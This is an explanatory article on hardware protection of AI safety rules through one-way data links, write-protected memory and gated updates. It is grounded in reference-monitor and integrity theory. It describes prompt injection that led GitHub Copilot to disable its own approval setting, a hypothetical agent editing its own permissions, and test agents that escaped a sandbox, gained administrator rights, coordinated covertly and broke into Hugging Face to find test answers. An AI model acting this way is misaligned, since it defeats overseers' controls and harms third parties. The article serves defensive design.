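# One-way data links and physically gated updates as hardware protection for AI safety rules

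## What are an AI system's safety rules, and how could they be changed from a distance?

An AI system's safety rules are the instructions, limits and permissions meant to govern what it may do. One rule might forbid a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and another might require a coding assistant to get a person's approval before running a command. The rules exist as data in a computer, and anyone who can write to that data can change them. Remote tampering means changing the rules through data or network access, without touching the hardware. It also includes changing the program that enforces the rules, because a rule has no effect if no program checks it.

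Hardware can close off some of these routes. In the basic arrangement, a separate device, the rule store, holds the authoritative copy of the rules. It sends them out over a one-way link, or data diode, whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, so nothing on the network can send a change back. To change the rules, a person must go to the device and operate a physical gate, which may be a switch, a jumper or a cable plugged in for the update. Most of these parts are older than modern AI. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) names nuclear power plants and government bodies that handle classified information as the main users of data diodes. The theory behind such devices goes back to work on shared military computers in the 1970s.

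### Where the rules sit

Some safety rules have no text at all. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of weights: billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is what its developers want. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the resulting disposition spreads over the weights, with no line in any file where a reader could find it. A deployed model reads its weights and normally does not write to them. The people who can write to them are those who run further training or who can replace the file on the server, and an intruder with their passwords can do whatever they can. (A learned rule may also fail with every weight intact, which is a different problem from tampering.)

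Other rules are written in ordinary prose. A chatbot's operator puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every conversation, and the operator's staff can edit it. AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line, also read instruction files in their project's folder, with names like CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Anyone who can edit the project can edit those files, often including the agent itself. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to police such agents, notes that agents increasingly maintain these files themselves. It also notes that a model follows written instructions only with some probability, so such rules guide the model without constraining it.

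Many operators add a filter model, a second AI model that reads the main model's incoming requests, answers or planned actions and blocks any it classes as unsafe. Its rules are also weights and instructions. The operator writes them, and the main model usually has no access to them, which is an advantage over rules kept in a file in the project folder.

Permission files and policy programs are more exact. A permission file might list the commands that an agent may run without asking. A policy program compares each proposed action with such a list. It is the clearest example of an enforcer, a component outside the AI model that checks proposed actions against the rules. Some enforcers work where the agent calls a tool, while others work in the operating system and limit the files and network connections a program can reach. The user or an administrator writes the permissions, but any program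 running under the same account, including the agent, can also write them unless someone has prevented it.

Firmware sits below all of this. It is the software stored on a chip or circuit board, and part of it runs before the operating system starts. The manufacturer writes it, but on many machines an administrator can start a firmware update from the operating system, so an intruder with an administrator's rights may be able to start one too. Storing a safety rule in firmware does not by itself protect the rule from remote changes.

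### Who could change them remotely

The most familiar threat is an outside intruder, who may need only to plant text where an AI system will read it. Because of a flaw, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot could modify files in a project without the user's approval, including the file that held its own settings. One of those settings made it stop and ask for approval, so instructions hidden in the source code could lead the assistant to turn that setting off. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* gives 12 August 2025 as the date of disclosure and reports Microsoft's severity score as 7.8 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed no known exploitation but rated the potential technical impact as "total". Embrace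 The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, written by the person who found the flaw, mentions a similar discovery in another coding agent a few days earlier and calls the pattern "not uncommon".

According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found that even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model he tested, could be tricked reliably, and he concluded that user confirmations remain necessary for now. That seems right, though later models may well do better. But the Copilot flaw allowed an attacker to remove those confirmations, and they protect the user only if the assistant cannot turn them off.

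An insider with remote access can change the rules more easily. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, bypassing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo, and Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI never named the person, as Neowin notes, but it responded with new measures to stop employees from altering prompts without review, which suggests that an insider made the change. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

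xAI also began to publish Grok's prompts. Publication gives outsiders something close to a reference copy, an authoritative version of the rules against which one can check any copy in use. It does not show them which prompt is actually running, and it would have done nothing at 3:15 in the morning to stop the edit.

An agent can also change its own safety rules without an attacker's involvement, if its task leads it to the file that contains them. Suppose an agent is told to get a program to compile, and a line in its settings blocks a command that would do it. The agent could edit that line just to finish the task. This example is hypothetical, but Copilot had the access it requires, and agents that maintain their own instruction files have it by design. In the Copilot case, the attacker would have supplied only text, and the assistant would have made the change itself, using permissions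 its developers had given it.

### Why a program that can edit its limits has none

If an enforcer permits only the actions on a list, and editing that list is one of them, the program can take any unlisted action by first adding it to the list. Each step complies with the rules in force when the program takes it, so an enforcer that works perfectly allows both. The rules therefore restrict the program only as long as it leaves them unchanged.

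Locking the list itself is not enough. Multics, a shared computer system of the 1970s, kept the access list for each file in the directory that contained the file. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) points out that a program that could modify the directory could therefore give itself access to the file and, by repeating this step, to everything further down the directory tree. By the same reasoning, an AI system also needs locks on the program that reads the rules, the setting that specifies where the program finds them, and the update tool that can replace either the program or the setting.

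The US Air Force had met this problem by 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. Keeping outsiders off the machine would not stop a dangerous user who was authorized to use it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that such a user could modify the operating system so that it bypassed or suspended its own controls. An AI agent with a command line is in much the same position.

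Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. A "reference" here is any attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and the monitor checks every one of them against a table of authorised uses. The rows of the table list those who act, the columns list the things they act on, and each cell gives the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. Anderson made three demands of the mechanism that does the checking:

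- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that someone can alter has no validity.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same demands.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that the other two conditions hold.

The report applied these demands to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, and the system failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed input or output, it called on the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system did its own checking, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and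 several teams of testers had already broken into it.

Today's AI protections meet Anderson's requirements unevenly. Copilot's approval setting was not tamper-proof. A filter model with billions of weights is larger than anything Anderson would have accepted as small enough to analyse. Checks on tool calls struggle to meet the requirement that they always be invoked, because an agent can write a script in one step and run it in the next, when the check examines only a harmless-looking request to run a script. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by replaying 114 simulated rule violations by coding agents. Three kinds of check at the level of prompts or tool calls detected between 34 and 40 percent of the violations, and did worst where the forbidden effect was hidden inside another program. Their own enforcer, which works in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, detected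 77 percent. Anderson's argument would predict that the kernel enforcer does better, but the exact figures deserve some caution because Zheng and colleagues designed that enforcer and tested it on violations generated by a language model.

Anderson was explicit that the reference monitor relies on things it does not provide. The system must be able to identify its users, the hardware must work, and someone must have secured the building, the storage media and the communication lines.

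### Integrity and secrecy

Anderson's monitor needs a policy to enforce, and an integrity policy suits safety rules best. In a 1977 MITRE report, Kenneth Biba starts from the dictionary definition of integrity as uncompromising adherence to a code, without judging whether the code is good. A component has integrity if it keeps behaving as its creator intended, and the policy is meant to stop others from corrupting it. This definition fits hardware protection well because a rule store can preserve bad rules as reliably as good ones.

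The Biba model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level, according to how much harm its corruption could do. Write il(s) for the level of a program s and il(o) for the level of a data object o. The strict version of the policy then has two main conditions:

- s may read o only if il(o) ≥ il(s)
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

These conditions mean that no program reads data less trustworthy than itself or writes to data more trustworthy than itself. Both are needed to ensure that information passing through a chain of programs, however long, can stay at the same integrity level or move to a lower one, but never to a higher one. For example, if one program reads o₁ and writes o₂, and another reads o₂ and writes o₃, then il(o₁) ≥ il(o₂) ≥ il(o₃).

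The Copilot flaw is a chain of this sort running in the wrong direction. A low-integrity source file, which a stranger could have written, influenced the assistant, and the assistant then wrote to its high-integrity settings. Strict integrity would have broken the chain whichever level the assistant was given, because a high-integrity assistant could not have read the file and a low-integrity one could not have changed the settings.

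An assistant that is not allowed to read untrusted text is not much use, and Biba himself noted that the strict policy puts many objects out of a program's reach. He described two less strict versions. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it loses the right to modify anything above that level. An agent that had opened an unknown web page could no longer edit its own permissions. Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed and a program may read anything, but it must make sure that bad input does not corrupt its work. For an AI agent, this means relying on the model to resist prompt injection, which Stepankin found models could not reliably do. The simplest solution may be to give the agent a permanently low level, so that it can read anything but cannot change its rules.

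MITRE's report also classifies threats as external if they come from another part of the system, or internal if they come from the component itself, as with self-modifying code. Biba concluded that access control cannot in general stop internal threats, and left them to program verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. Nobody can currently verify a large language model this way. But designers can put the rules and their enforcer in a separate component from the AI, so that any attempt by the AI to rewrite them becomes an external threat, which access control can deal with. This is much of the case for keeping them separate.

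The counterpart for secrecy came first. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) sets out a model in which information may flow only towards higher classification. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the model's two conditions. Nobody may read material classified above their own clearance, and an untrusted program may not write to anything classified below the level at which it is working. Without the second condition, a malicious program could copy a secret into a file with a lower label, where someone with a low clearance could read it without breaking the first.

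Bell and LaPadula's conditions protect secrecy by forbidding reading from a higher level and writing to a lower one. Biba's conditions reverse these to protect integrity, forbidding reading from a lower level and writing to a higher one. A data diode can physically enforce either direction of flow. A firewall does so in software, and Story and den Besten note that an intruder who compromises the firewall can change its rules.

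### Hashes and signatures

Access control tries to prevent unauthorized changes to the rules, and two tools from cryptography help detect changes that have already happened. One is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a quite different hash, and with a good formula nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. An operator can record the hash of the approved rules, then compute it again later to check whether the rules have changed. The check is useless if an intruder could also have replaced the recorded hash, so the record needs better protection than the file.

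A digital signature removes part of that difficulty. The person who approves the rules holds a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made from this file with that private key, but cannot use the public key to produce a new signature. A device that stores the public key can therefore accept a signed update over an untrusted network. The stored public key still needs guarding because an intruder might swap it for another, and so does the private key because whoever holds it can sign anything. A signature would not have helped in the Grok affair if the person who changed the prompt had also been able to sign it.

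### Fixed and adjustable rules

All this would be simpler if every rule could be written once and locked away. Zheng and colleagues looked at whether that is realistic. They collected the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and split them into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 told an agent to do something or not to do it. Of those, 1,127 concerned things a computer can observe, such as a command or a change to a file. The authors then considered what an enforcer would have to know before it could apply each one:

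| What the rule requires | Share of the 1,127 rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own text | 26.4% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Knowledge of the project | 64.2% | Run the full test suite before committing |
| Knowledge of the current task | 9.4% | Do not update dependencies without approval |

An enforcer cannot apply the rule about the test suite until someone specifies which command runs the project's tests. The agent has read the project, so it is well placed to supply that command. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents must be able to write rules, and that a fixed set could cover only the quarter of rules that are self-contained.

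The study does not show that three quarters of *safety* rules need this treatment, because its sample comes from programmers' instruction files, most of which deal with tests, formatting and release procedures. A language model also assigned the labels, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Rules about catastrophic misuse might be more self-contained than rules about test suites, or they might be much vaguer. But the study classes one of its security examples, a rule that data from a file of passwords and keys must not reach the network, as dependent on the project.

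One proposal divides the rules into a fixed set, called the floor, and an adjustable set. A privileged process loads the floor before the agent starts, and the agent cannot write to it. While running, the agent may add adjustable rules for itself and any helper programs it launches, and a checker in the kernel rejects every addition that would remove or weaken an inherited rule. Some floor rules contain exceptions ("unless the tests have passed"), and an agent might try to add a rule whose only effect is to make an exception apply, so the checker has to catch those additions too. If an attacker takes over the agent completely, the worst outcome for the rules is that the agent adds none and the floor stays unchanged.

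In this scheme, a rule is fixed because of when it is loaded and because it cannot be changed afterwards, regardless of who wrote it. In one test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, an AI agent wrote the rules that went into the floor, and the system prevented 74 percent of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

The floor is a set of safety rules that the agent cannot edit. A hardware rule store would also provide this, but here only software protects the rules. The enforcement engine is small, as Anderson recommended, at about 1,800 lines of code. However, it runs inside the Linux kernel, which has many millions of lines, and Zheng and colleagues' design does not defend against a compromised kernel. An intruder who gained control of the kernel over the network could rewrite the floor.

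## How does a one-way link work, and what does it protect?

Moving the rules to a second machine protects them from an intruder in the first machine's kernel only if the intruder cannot reach the second machine. An ordinary network cable carries traffic both ways, while a one-way link carries it in only one direction.

### Building one from ordinary parts

Optical fibre suits one-way links because much fibre equipment uses separate strands for sending and receiving. A light source at one end of a strand flashes, and a sensor at the other end turns the flashes back into electrical signals. If someone removes the strand that runs from B to A, A can still send to B, but B cannot reply. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes the basic design, a light-emitting diode facing a photodetector. Curt Nilsen, a manager at Sandia, devised it while working on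 arms-control monitoring because he wanted people on both classified and unclassified computers to see the same unclassified data.

Story and den Besten built their diode from parts that anyone can buy. The main ones are two media converters, small boxes that translate between copper network cable and fibre, each with a transmit port and a receive port. The assembly has five steps:

1. Connect the sending computer to one converter and the receiving computer to the other with copper cable.
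2. Run a fibre from the first converter's transmit port to a splitter, which divides the light between two outputs.
3. Run a fibre from one output to the second converter's receive port. This path carries the data.
4. Run a fibre from the other output back to the first converter's own receive port.
5. Cover the second converter's transmit port with electrical tape.

The fibre in step 4 carries only the first converter's own light, so it is not a return path from the receiving side. Network equipment checks for an incoming signal and negotiates the terms of a connection before it sends data. Without the return strand, that negotiation would fail and no data would flow, so the loop gives the converter its own light to detect. Earlier designs used a separate light source. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, added a third fibre transceiver solely to shine a steady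 signal at the sender. A US Navy patent, Schaeffer (2007), *One-way network transmission interface unit*, used an optical signal generator for the same purpose.

The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. The commercial hardware need not be much more complicated. BAE Systems, a defence company, describes its diode as a simple repeater that takes in light at one port and sends it out at another, with electronics that block signals in the other direction. The company also supplies transfer software for the servers on both sides. Buyers presumably pay more for the software, support and official approval than for the optics. Vendors publish no reliability figures, as Story and den Besten note, so there is no public evidence on whether the expensive products lose less data.

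Governments have used such devices for decades. Stevens cites a 1988 paper that called the device a digital diode. Australia's defence research agency, now DST Group, dates its system, Starlight, to 1992 and licensed it to a company in 1996. The agency lists two Australian government departments and five other countries among the users.

### Sending data when nothing can come back

The hardware can be cheap, but most internet traffic can't cross a diode because it uses a protocol called TCP. In TCP, two machines exchange messages to open a connection before any data moves, and the sender retransmits any data the receiver doesn't acknowledge. Over a diode, the first message gets no reply, so the connection never opens. Even looking up the receiver's hardware address normally requires a reply, and Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand for some of the programs they tested. Diode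 software therefore uses UDP, a simpler protocol that sends packets of data without waiting for a reply. The drawback is that the sender isn't notified when a packet is lost.

So the sender has to transmit the spare data in advance. It can send everything twice, but forward error correction requires less extra data. The sender computes extra packets from the data, and the receiver uses the packets that arrive to reconstruct the missing ones. Suppose the data consists of two numbers, A and B, and the sender also transmits their sum. If B goes missing, the receiver subtracts A from the sum to recover it. Real schemes work with much larger groups of packets and can recover several losses at once.

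An example shows how much the spare data can matter. Take a transfer of 1,000 packets, and suppose that each has a 0.1% chance of going missing, independently of the others. The transfer succeeds only if every packet arrives:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the sender transmits each packet twice. A packet is missing only if both copies are, which has a probability of 0.001², or one in a million:

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

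Sending each packet twice raises the success rate from about 37% to about 99.9%. The second figure comes from squaring the loss rate, which is valid only if losing the first copy doesn't make losing the second more likely. Suppose the average loss rate is still 0.1%, but losses come in runs of ten consecutive packets, with one run in every 10,000 packets on average. Sending everything once then works about 90% of the time, because most transfers meet no run. Sending each packet twice in immediate succession lowers that to about 82%. The stream is twice as long, so it is about twice as likely to meet a run, and any run of ten destroys both copies of at least four packets. If the two copies are sent 100 packets apart, a single run can't destroy both, and fewer than one transfer in a thousand fails.

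In practice, packets are lost in runs. Story and den Besten sent a billion bits of random data through their diode, compared hashes of the data sent and received, and repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of settings. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the diode and were then lost inside the receiving computer. The operating system holds incoming packets in a small buffer until a program collects them. If the program is too slow, the buffer overflows and the next few packets are dropped. On Apple computers with a larger buffer, the few transfers that failed each lost between 13 and 80 packets in a row.

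Sending data more slowly sometimes caused more transfers to fail. When the receiving program used a single thread both to collect packets and to write them out, 99.6% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 33% at half a gigabit per second. With a separate thread for writing, every transfer at the slower speed succeeded.

They also compared three existing programs with pydiode, which they wrote themselves. The times below are for Linux.

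| Program | Protection against loss | Success rate before tuning | Fastest setting with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | None (no relevant settings) |
| UDPcast | Error correction | 77–83% with correction off | 3.98 seconds |
| lidi | Error correction | 99.29% | 1.61 seconds |
| pydiode | Sends each packet twice | 100% | 2.35 seconds |

Very little packet loss is enough to produce a figure like netcat's. Each transfer took about 7,600 packets at the packet size it used, so losing one in 120,000 would have been enough if the losses had been independent. Lidi became reliable only when its correction data grew from 2% of the original data to 50%, which fits with losses that hit many neighbouring packets at once. Pydiode sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, so the two copies of each packet are 100 packets apart. That spacing covers most of the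 observed runs of lost packets, though at least one trial with a simpler test program lost 109 packets close together.

The tests cover one diode and two kinds of computer, and 10,000 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. This uncertainty hardly matters for safety rules, because a file of rules is tiny compared with a billion bits and the store can send it again every minute. Even if each attempt had only the 37% chance of success in the example above, at least one of ten separate attempts would get through 99% of the time.

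The size of the software matters more, because someone has to check it. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code and UDPcast has 7,709. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own but depends on third-party packages with another 887,355, so it falls far short of Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

Occasional data loss is easy to repair, but the lack of a reply is a harder problem because the sender cannot tell whether the new rules arrived. Stevens gave each transmission a serial number and suggested that the sender also transmit regular summaries, so that software on the receiving side could list whatever was missing. A person would then report the list to the sender. Stevens ruled out returning it electronically because that would open the channel the diode exists to close. An enforcer could use the same method and treat a gap in the numbers or a long period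 without transmissions as a fault.

### Keeping secrets in, or keeping commands out

The same hardware can protect secrets or protect data from tampering, depending on its direction. Traditionally, it points towards a classified network, which lets the network receive outside data without releasing its secrets. The US standards body NIST has a security control, AC-4(7), that calls for hardware to enforce one-way flows. The accompanying guidance, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(7) One-Way Flow Mechanisms*, mentions only the traditional direction.

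Stevens also considered the reverse, where a diode points out of a tightly controlled network towards one that holds equally sensitive material but is under looser control. The controlled network can send data out, but nobody on the other network, including its administrators, can break in through the link. One of the examples is a database whose owner is responsible for keeping it correct. Other organisations receive a copy and can do what they like with it without affecting the original. The diode enforces Biba's ban on writing to more trustworthy data in hardware, and safety rules need a link in this direction.

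A diode that points into a classified network can let a virus in, and one that points out of a controlled network can let secrets out if malicious software on the protected side sends them. Leaks are usually an acceptable risk for a rule store, since many safety rules could be public anyway. But keeping the private key that signs updates on the same machine would be unwise, because malicious software could send it out over the link.

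### A rule store behind a diode

The simplest layout has three machines in a row. The rule store sends the rules through a diode to the enforcer. The AI has an ordinary two-way connection to the enforcer but no cable to the store. It submits each proposed action to the enforcer, which compares the action with the rules and either passes it on to the tool that carries it out or returns a refusal.

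An intruder who has taken over the AI completely can send the enforcer anything, but cannot change the rules in the store, because no data travels from the enforcer to the store. The layout therefore protects the reference copy from remote tampering.

The enforcer is still exposed because it has to read the AI's requests, which come from the least trusted of the three machines. Programs that read complicated input often have bugs, and some bugs let a carefully written input take control of the program. An intruder who found such a bug could overwrite the enforcer's working copy of the rules or change the program so that it skipped the check. The store would go on sending the correct rules every minute, but the enforcer would discard them. Nobody could detect this from the store, because the link carries no data back to it.

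Adding another diode does not remove this exposure. If it points from the AI to the enforcer, it still lets malicious requests through, but it stops refusals and results from reaching the AI, which can then do little useful work. Moving the check into the store would expose the store, because some machine has to read what the AI has written to judge it. A diode lets designers choose which machine that is, so they can keep the reference copy on a different one.

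The main benefit is therefore recovery after an intrusion. The operator can wipe the enforcer and reload rules that nobody on the network could have altered. Without a separate store, the operator would first have to work out which copy of the rules to trust. Recovery also requires a trustworthy copy of the enforcer's program. Detecting altered rules is harder. The enforcer could send a hash of its current rules to a separate monitoring machine over another one-way link, but an intruder who controlled the enforcer could make it send the hash of the correct rules while applying different ones.

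### How much does physics enforce?

According to Archer News' *Trying to break the "unbreakable"*, some advertising describes data diodes as "unhackable" and "enforced by physics". The second phrase is accurate in one respect, since data cannot cross a missing fibre. Stevens reduced the guarantee to two facts that a person can check. No fibre runs from the receiving side's transmit port to the sending side's receive port, and nobody has replaced the receiving side's light sensor with a part that can also emit light. For this reason, Stevens excludes fibre equipment that uses a single strand in both directions. If both facts hold, even malicious software on both computers cannot push data backwards through the link. No firewall gives a guarantee this strong that a person can confirm by inspection.

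Some related products are not fully one-way. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory designed a "data pump", which adds a small return channel for acknowledgements so that transfers can be more reliable. Stevens expected a pump to be much harder to evaluate than a diode, because the evaluator has to show that the return channel can carry nothing else. Anyone buying a one-way link for a rule store should check that it is not a pump.

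The guarantee also covers only the one-way link itself. In Story and den Besten's tests, an ordinary network cable connected the two Linux computers so that one could control the other, and both were connected to the university's network for remote management. This was reasonable for an experiment about packet loss, but it would have given little protection against an attack, because an intruder on the receiving computer could have tried to reach the sender over either of the other connections.

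A working installation can easily end up in the same state, for example when an administrator wants to restart the store from home or a supplier asks for a maintenance line. A US defence security guide reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015) forbids any connection between the two sides beyond the specified one-way flow, although it describes hardware enforcement as preferable, not mandatory, in high-risk settings. Stevens adds that the diode usually needs physical protection so that nobody can rewire it or run a cable around it. The physics of the link doesn't enforce these measures, so they depend on people following them.

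The link's guarantee also does not cover the programs at either end. For a rule store, the sending program runs on the protected side. An intruder on the network cannot reach it through the diode, but any flaw or malicious code it contained when it was installed is now inside the store. The receiving program runs on the enforcer, and anyone who controls the enforcer can make the program ignore what the store sends.

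A diode does not prevent harm in the permitted direction, because it transmits bad data as faithfully as good data. In 1999 Stevens considered viruses and word-processor files with malicious macros, and suggested filtering and virus checks on the receiving side, but warned that these offer much less assurance than the optics. In the rule-store layout, the corresponding danger is a bad set of rules. If someone puts a rule that permits everything into the store, the diode will deliver it to every enforcer. The diode also cannot show where data came from, so an enforcer that must reject rules from an impostor machine on the sending side would have to check a signature.

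Signals can also leave a computer by unintended physical routes. Monta Elkins, a researcher at FoxGuard Solutions, showed this in a model of a nuclear power plant, using a diode he had built to connect a computer inside the model to one outside. Archer News reports that Elkins put malware on the computers in the diode, which turned them into small radios. Their signals traveled in both directions, bypassing the one-way connection, and Elkins used this radio link to shut off the model's cooling.

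This attack is a counterexample to the claim that diodes are "unhackable", but it needed malware already inside the diode. The companies that Archer News contacted said the attack did not affect their products. Owl Cyber Defense and Waterfall Security Solutions called their devices more complex than Elkins's, and Advenica said it had taken such attacks into account. These are the vendors' own assurances, although Elkins agreed that his diode was not a copy of the ones in real plants. With a rule store, the malware would have to be in the diode's computer on the store's side, which an intruder on the network could not reach through the one-way connection. It could arrive in an update or in the equipment as delivered, and a radio link would then let someone outside send data towards the store. Elkins still recommends diodes, backed by ordinary security measures.

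### Would a diode have stopped the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OPSWAT, which sells data diodes, used the incident to promote them. In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta argues that the isolation failed because only software enforced it, and that a diode-based design would have blocked the attack at every stage.

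OpenAI published a technical report in August that makes it possible to check this. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but some of the work required software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package service that obtained them from public sources. In a July statement quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI said that installing packages through this service was the only network access the tests had.

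From 8 July agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service, which became their main way out to the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems in search of answers to the test. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company linked the activity to the break-in Hugging Face had already disclosed.

A package service of this kind is designed to communicate in both directions. When an agent asks for a package the service does not have, the service requests it from a public source, stores a copy and passes it on. The agents exploited its ability to send requests outside on their behalf. A diode pointing into the test environment would have made this impossible, because no request could have left. Dutta accepts that requests cannot leave. In OPSWAT's design, the environment is "fully islanded", and an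 internal registry with no route to the internet receives approved software through the diode.

The package service could then no longer have fetched packages on demand. Someone would have had to choose every package and its dependencies in advance, in the right versions, and push them all in. This seems feasible for a fixed test like ExploitGym, because the operator could work out what each of its 898 tasks needs and load it before the agents start. But an agent might try to use a tool that nobody had expected, and its score would then partly depend on which packages had been loaded. Choosing packages is harder for training runs, which draw on many more kinds of task. Some of OpenAI's work also required web browsing, which is impossible in an islanded environment.

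The test results also have to get out, which requires a second one-way link pointing outwards. Two diodes in opposite directions can together form a two-way connection. For example, if a script outside reads a list of missing packages from the outgoing data and automatically sends those packages in, an agent could add its own requests to the list. Limiting the outbound speed would slow the theft of a large file, but not a one-line request. To keep the environment isolated, the operator would need a person, or a very strict checking program, between what comes out and what goes in.

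Dutta's claim also goes too far about what happened inside the environment. Agents had been using the package service as a message board since May, and in late June they gained administrator rights over it. An internal registry filled through a diode would still be shared, so agents that could write to it could leave each other messages and try to take it over. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) attributes the failure to bad design, because the environment isolated the agents from each other but left them a shared component with network access. A diode would have dealt with the network access, but someone would still have had to separate the agents from each other.

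Some workloads in the research environment could also reach the internet through a web cache separate from the package service. On 26 May, agents in one of these workloads used the cache to create a repository on Hugging Face's site and set up a relay there for further requests. A diode on only the package service would have left this route open.

So the claim holds for the break-in itself, provided that the test environment had no other connection to the outside. Unplugging the network cable would have stopped the break-in just as well, but a diode allows packages to keep reaching the environment without the cable, though they must be chosen in advance. OpenAI's response in July was more drastic, at least for a time. It initially denied the research workloads all outbound network access, and it blocked the package service and then removed it from that environment.

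## How can a reference copy be write-protected and still be updated?

A diode keeps network traffic out of the rule store, but the store's own software can normally still write to its memory. A bug in that software could damage the rules, and malicious code that arrived with the equipment could rewrite them. Write protection guards against both by having the hardware allow reads but block writes. But rules sometimes turn out to be wrong, and they can't be corrected unless someone can lift the protection.

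### What blocks a write

| Memory | What blocks a write | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | The bits are part of the chip's wiring | No, short of replacing the chip |
| One-time fuses | A blown fuse cannot return to its old state | No, but unblown fuses can still blow |
| Flash with a write-protect pin | A voltage on the pin locks the settings that make a region read-only | Yes, by changing the voltage and then the settings |
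| Flash with a lock until restart | The chip accepts no change to those settings while it has power | Yes, by turning the power off and on |
| Flash with a permanent lock | The chip never accepts a change to those settings again | No |

In mask ROM (read-only memory), the factory fixes each bit when it forms the layers of the chip, and no electrical signal can change the bits later. The first code an iPhone runs is stored this way, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, and it includes the public key for checking the next program. Correcting a mistake in mask ROM means making new chips. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) say in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that this limits mask ROM to game consoles and other specialised products where only the chip's manufacturer may approve software.

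One-time fuses let a customer write to the chip after manufacture. A metal fuse works like one in a house, where a large current melts a thin strip of metal. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a pulse of roughly 6 to 10 volts punctures the insulating layer and permanently changes the bit from 0 to 1. Some commercial chips combine fuses with mask ROM. Microchip's *Secure Boot ROM and eFuse* describes a family of processors with start-up code in mask ROM and keys in fuses.

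Fuse memory can still change after it is written, because any bit left at 0 can later become 1. A limit of 4, stored in binary as 0100, could become 12 (1100) but never 3 (0011). The Raspberry Pi microcontroller that Zonenberg and colleagues studied generates the necessary voltage itself, so changing a bit needs no outside equipment. A designer can lock the unused bits, or store each number twice, the second time with every 0 and 1 swapped. Blowing another fuse in either version then creates a mismatch that no further change can undo.

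That chip has 98,304 fuse bits, or about 12 kilobytes, enough for a few pages of rules. A designer with longer rules can keep them in ordinary memory and store only their hash in fuses. An intruder could then delete the rules but could not pass off others as genuine.

Zonenberg and colleagues also read the fuses with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument, although vendors had called this almost impossible. Preparing a chip took a day, and reading it took a few more hours. This matters much less for safety rules than for secret keys, because reading the fuses doesn't change them.

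Software can rewrite flash memory many times, so the memory's write protection comes from the control circuits on the chip. A few settings bits in the chip's status register mark part of the memory as read-only, and commands to erase or overwrite that part then have no effect. Winbond's *Safeguarding boot code and other critical data* describes a 16-megabyte chip whose three original settings bits could protect as little as a 64th of the memory, or 256 kilobytes. That is plenty for a list of rules and probably for a small enforcer too. A filter model with billions of weights would not fit even on the whole chip, so write-protecting one requires a different kind of storage.

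Winbond offers two further locks on the settings. One lasts until the power goes off, and the company considers it better for most users. The other is permanent. Because it also makes any bug in the protected region permanent, Winbond omits its instructions from the datasheet and gives them only to customers who apply.

### Circuits and settings

Write protection is only a setting, not a circuit, if an intruder who controls every program on the machine, including the operating system, could turn it off without touching the hardware.

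By this test, several protection features are settings. Renesas' *Flash protection schemes and methods* (2022) describes chips that can protect every block of memory after each restart, but a program can unprotect a block with a single command. Renesas chips also require a "write enable" command before any write. Renesas says this step only guards against accidents, and an intruder would send the extra command too.

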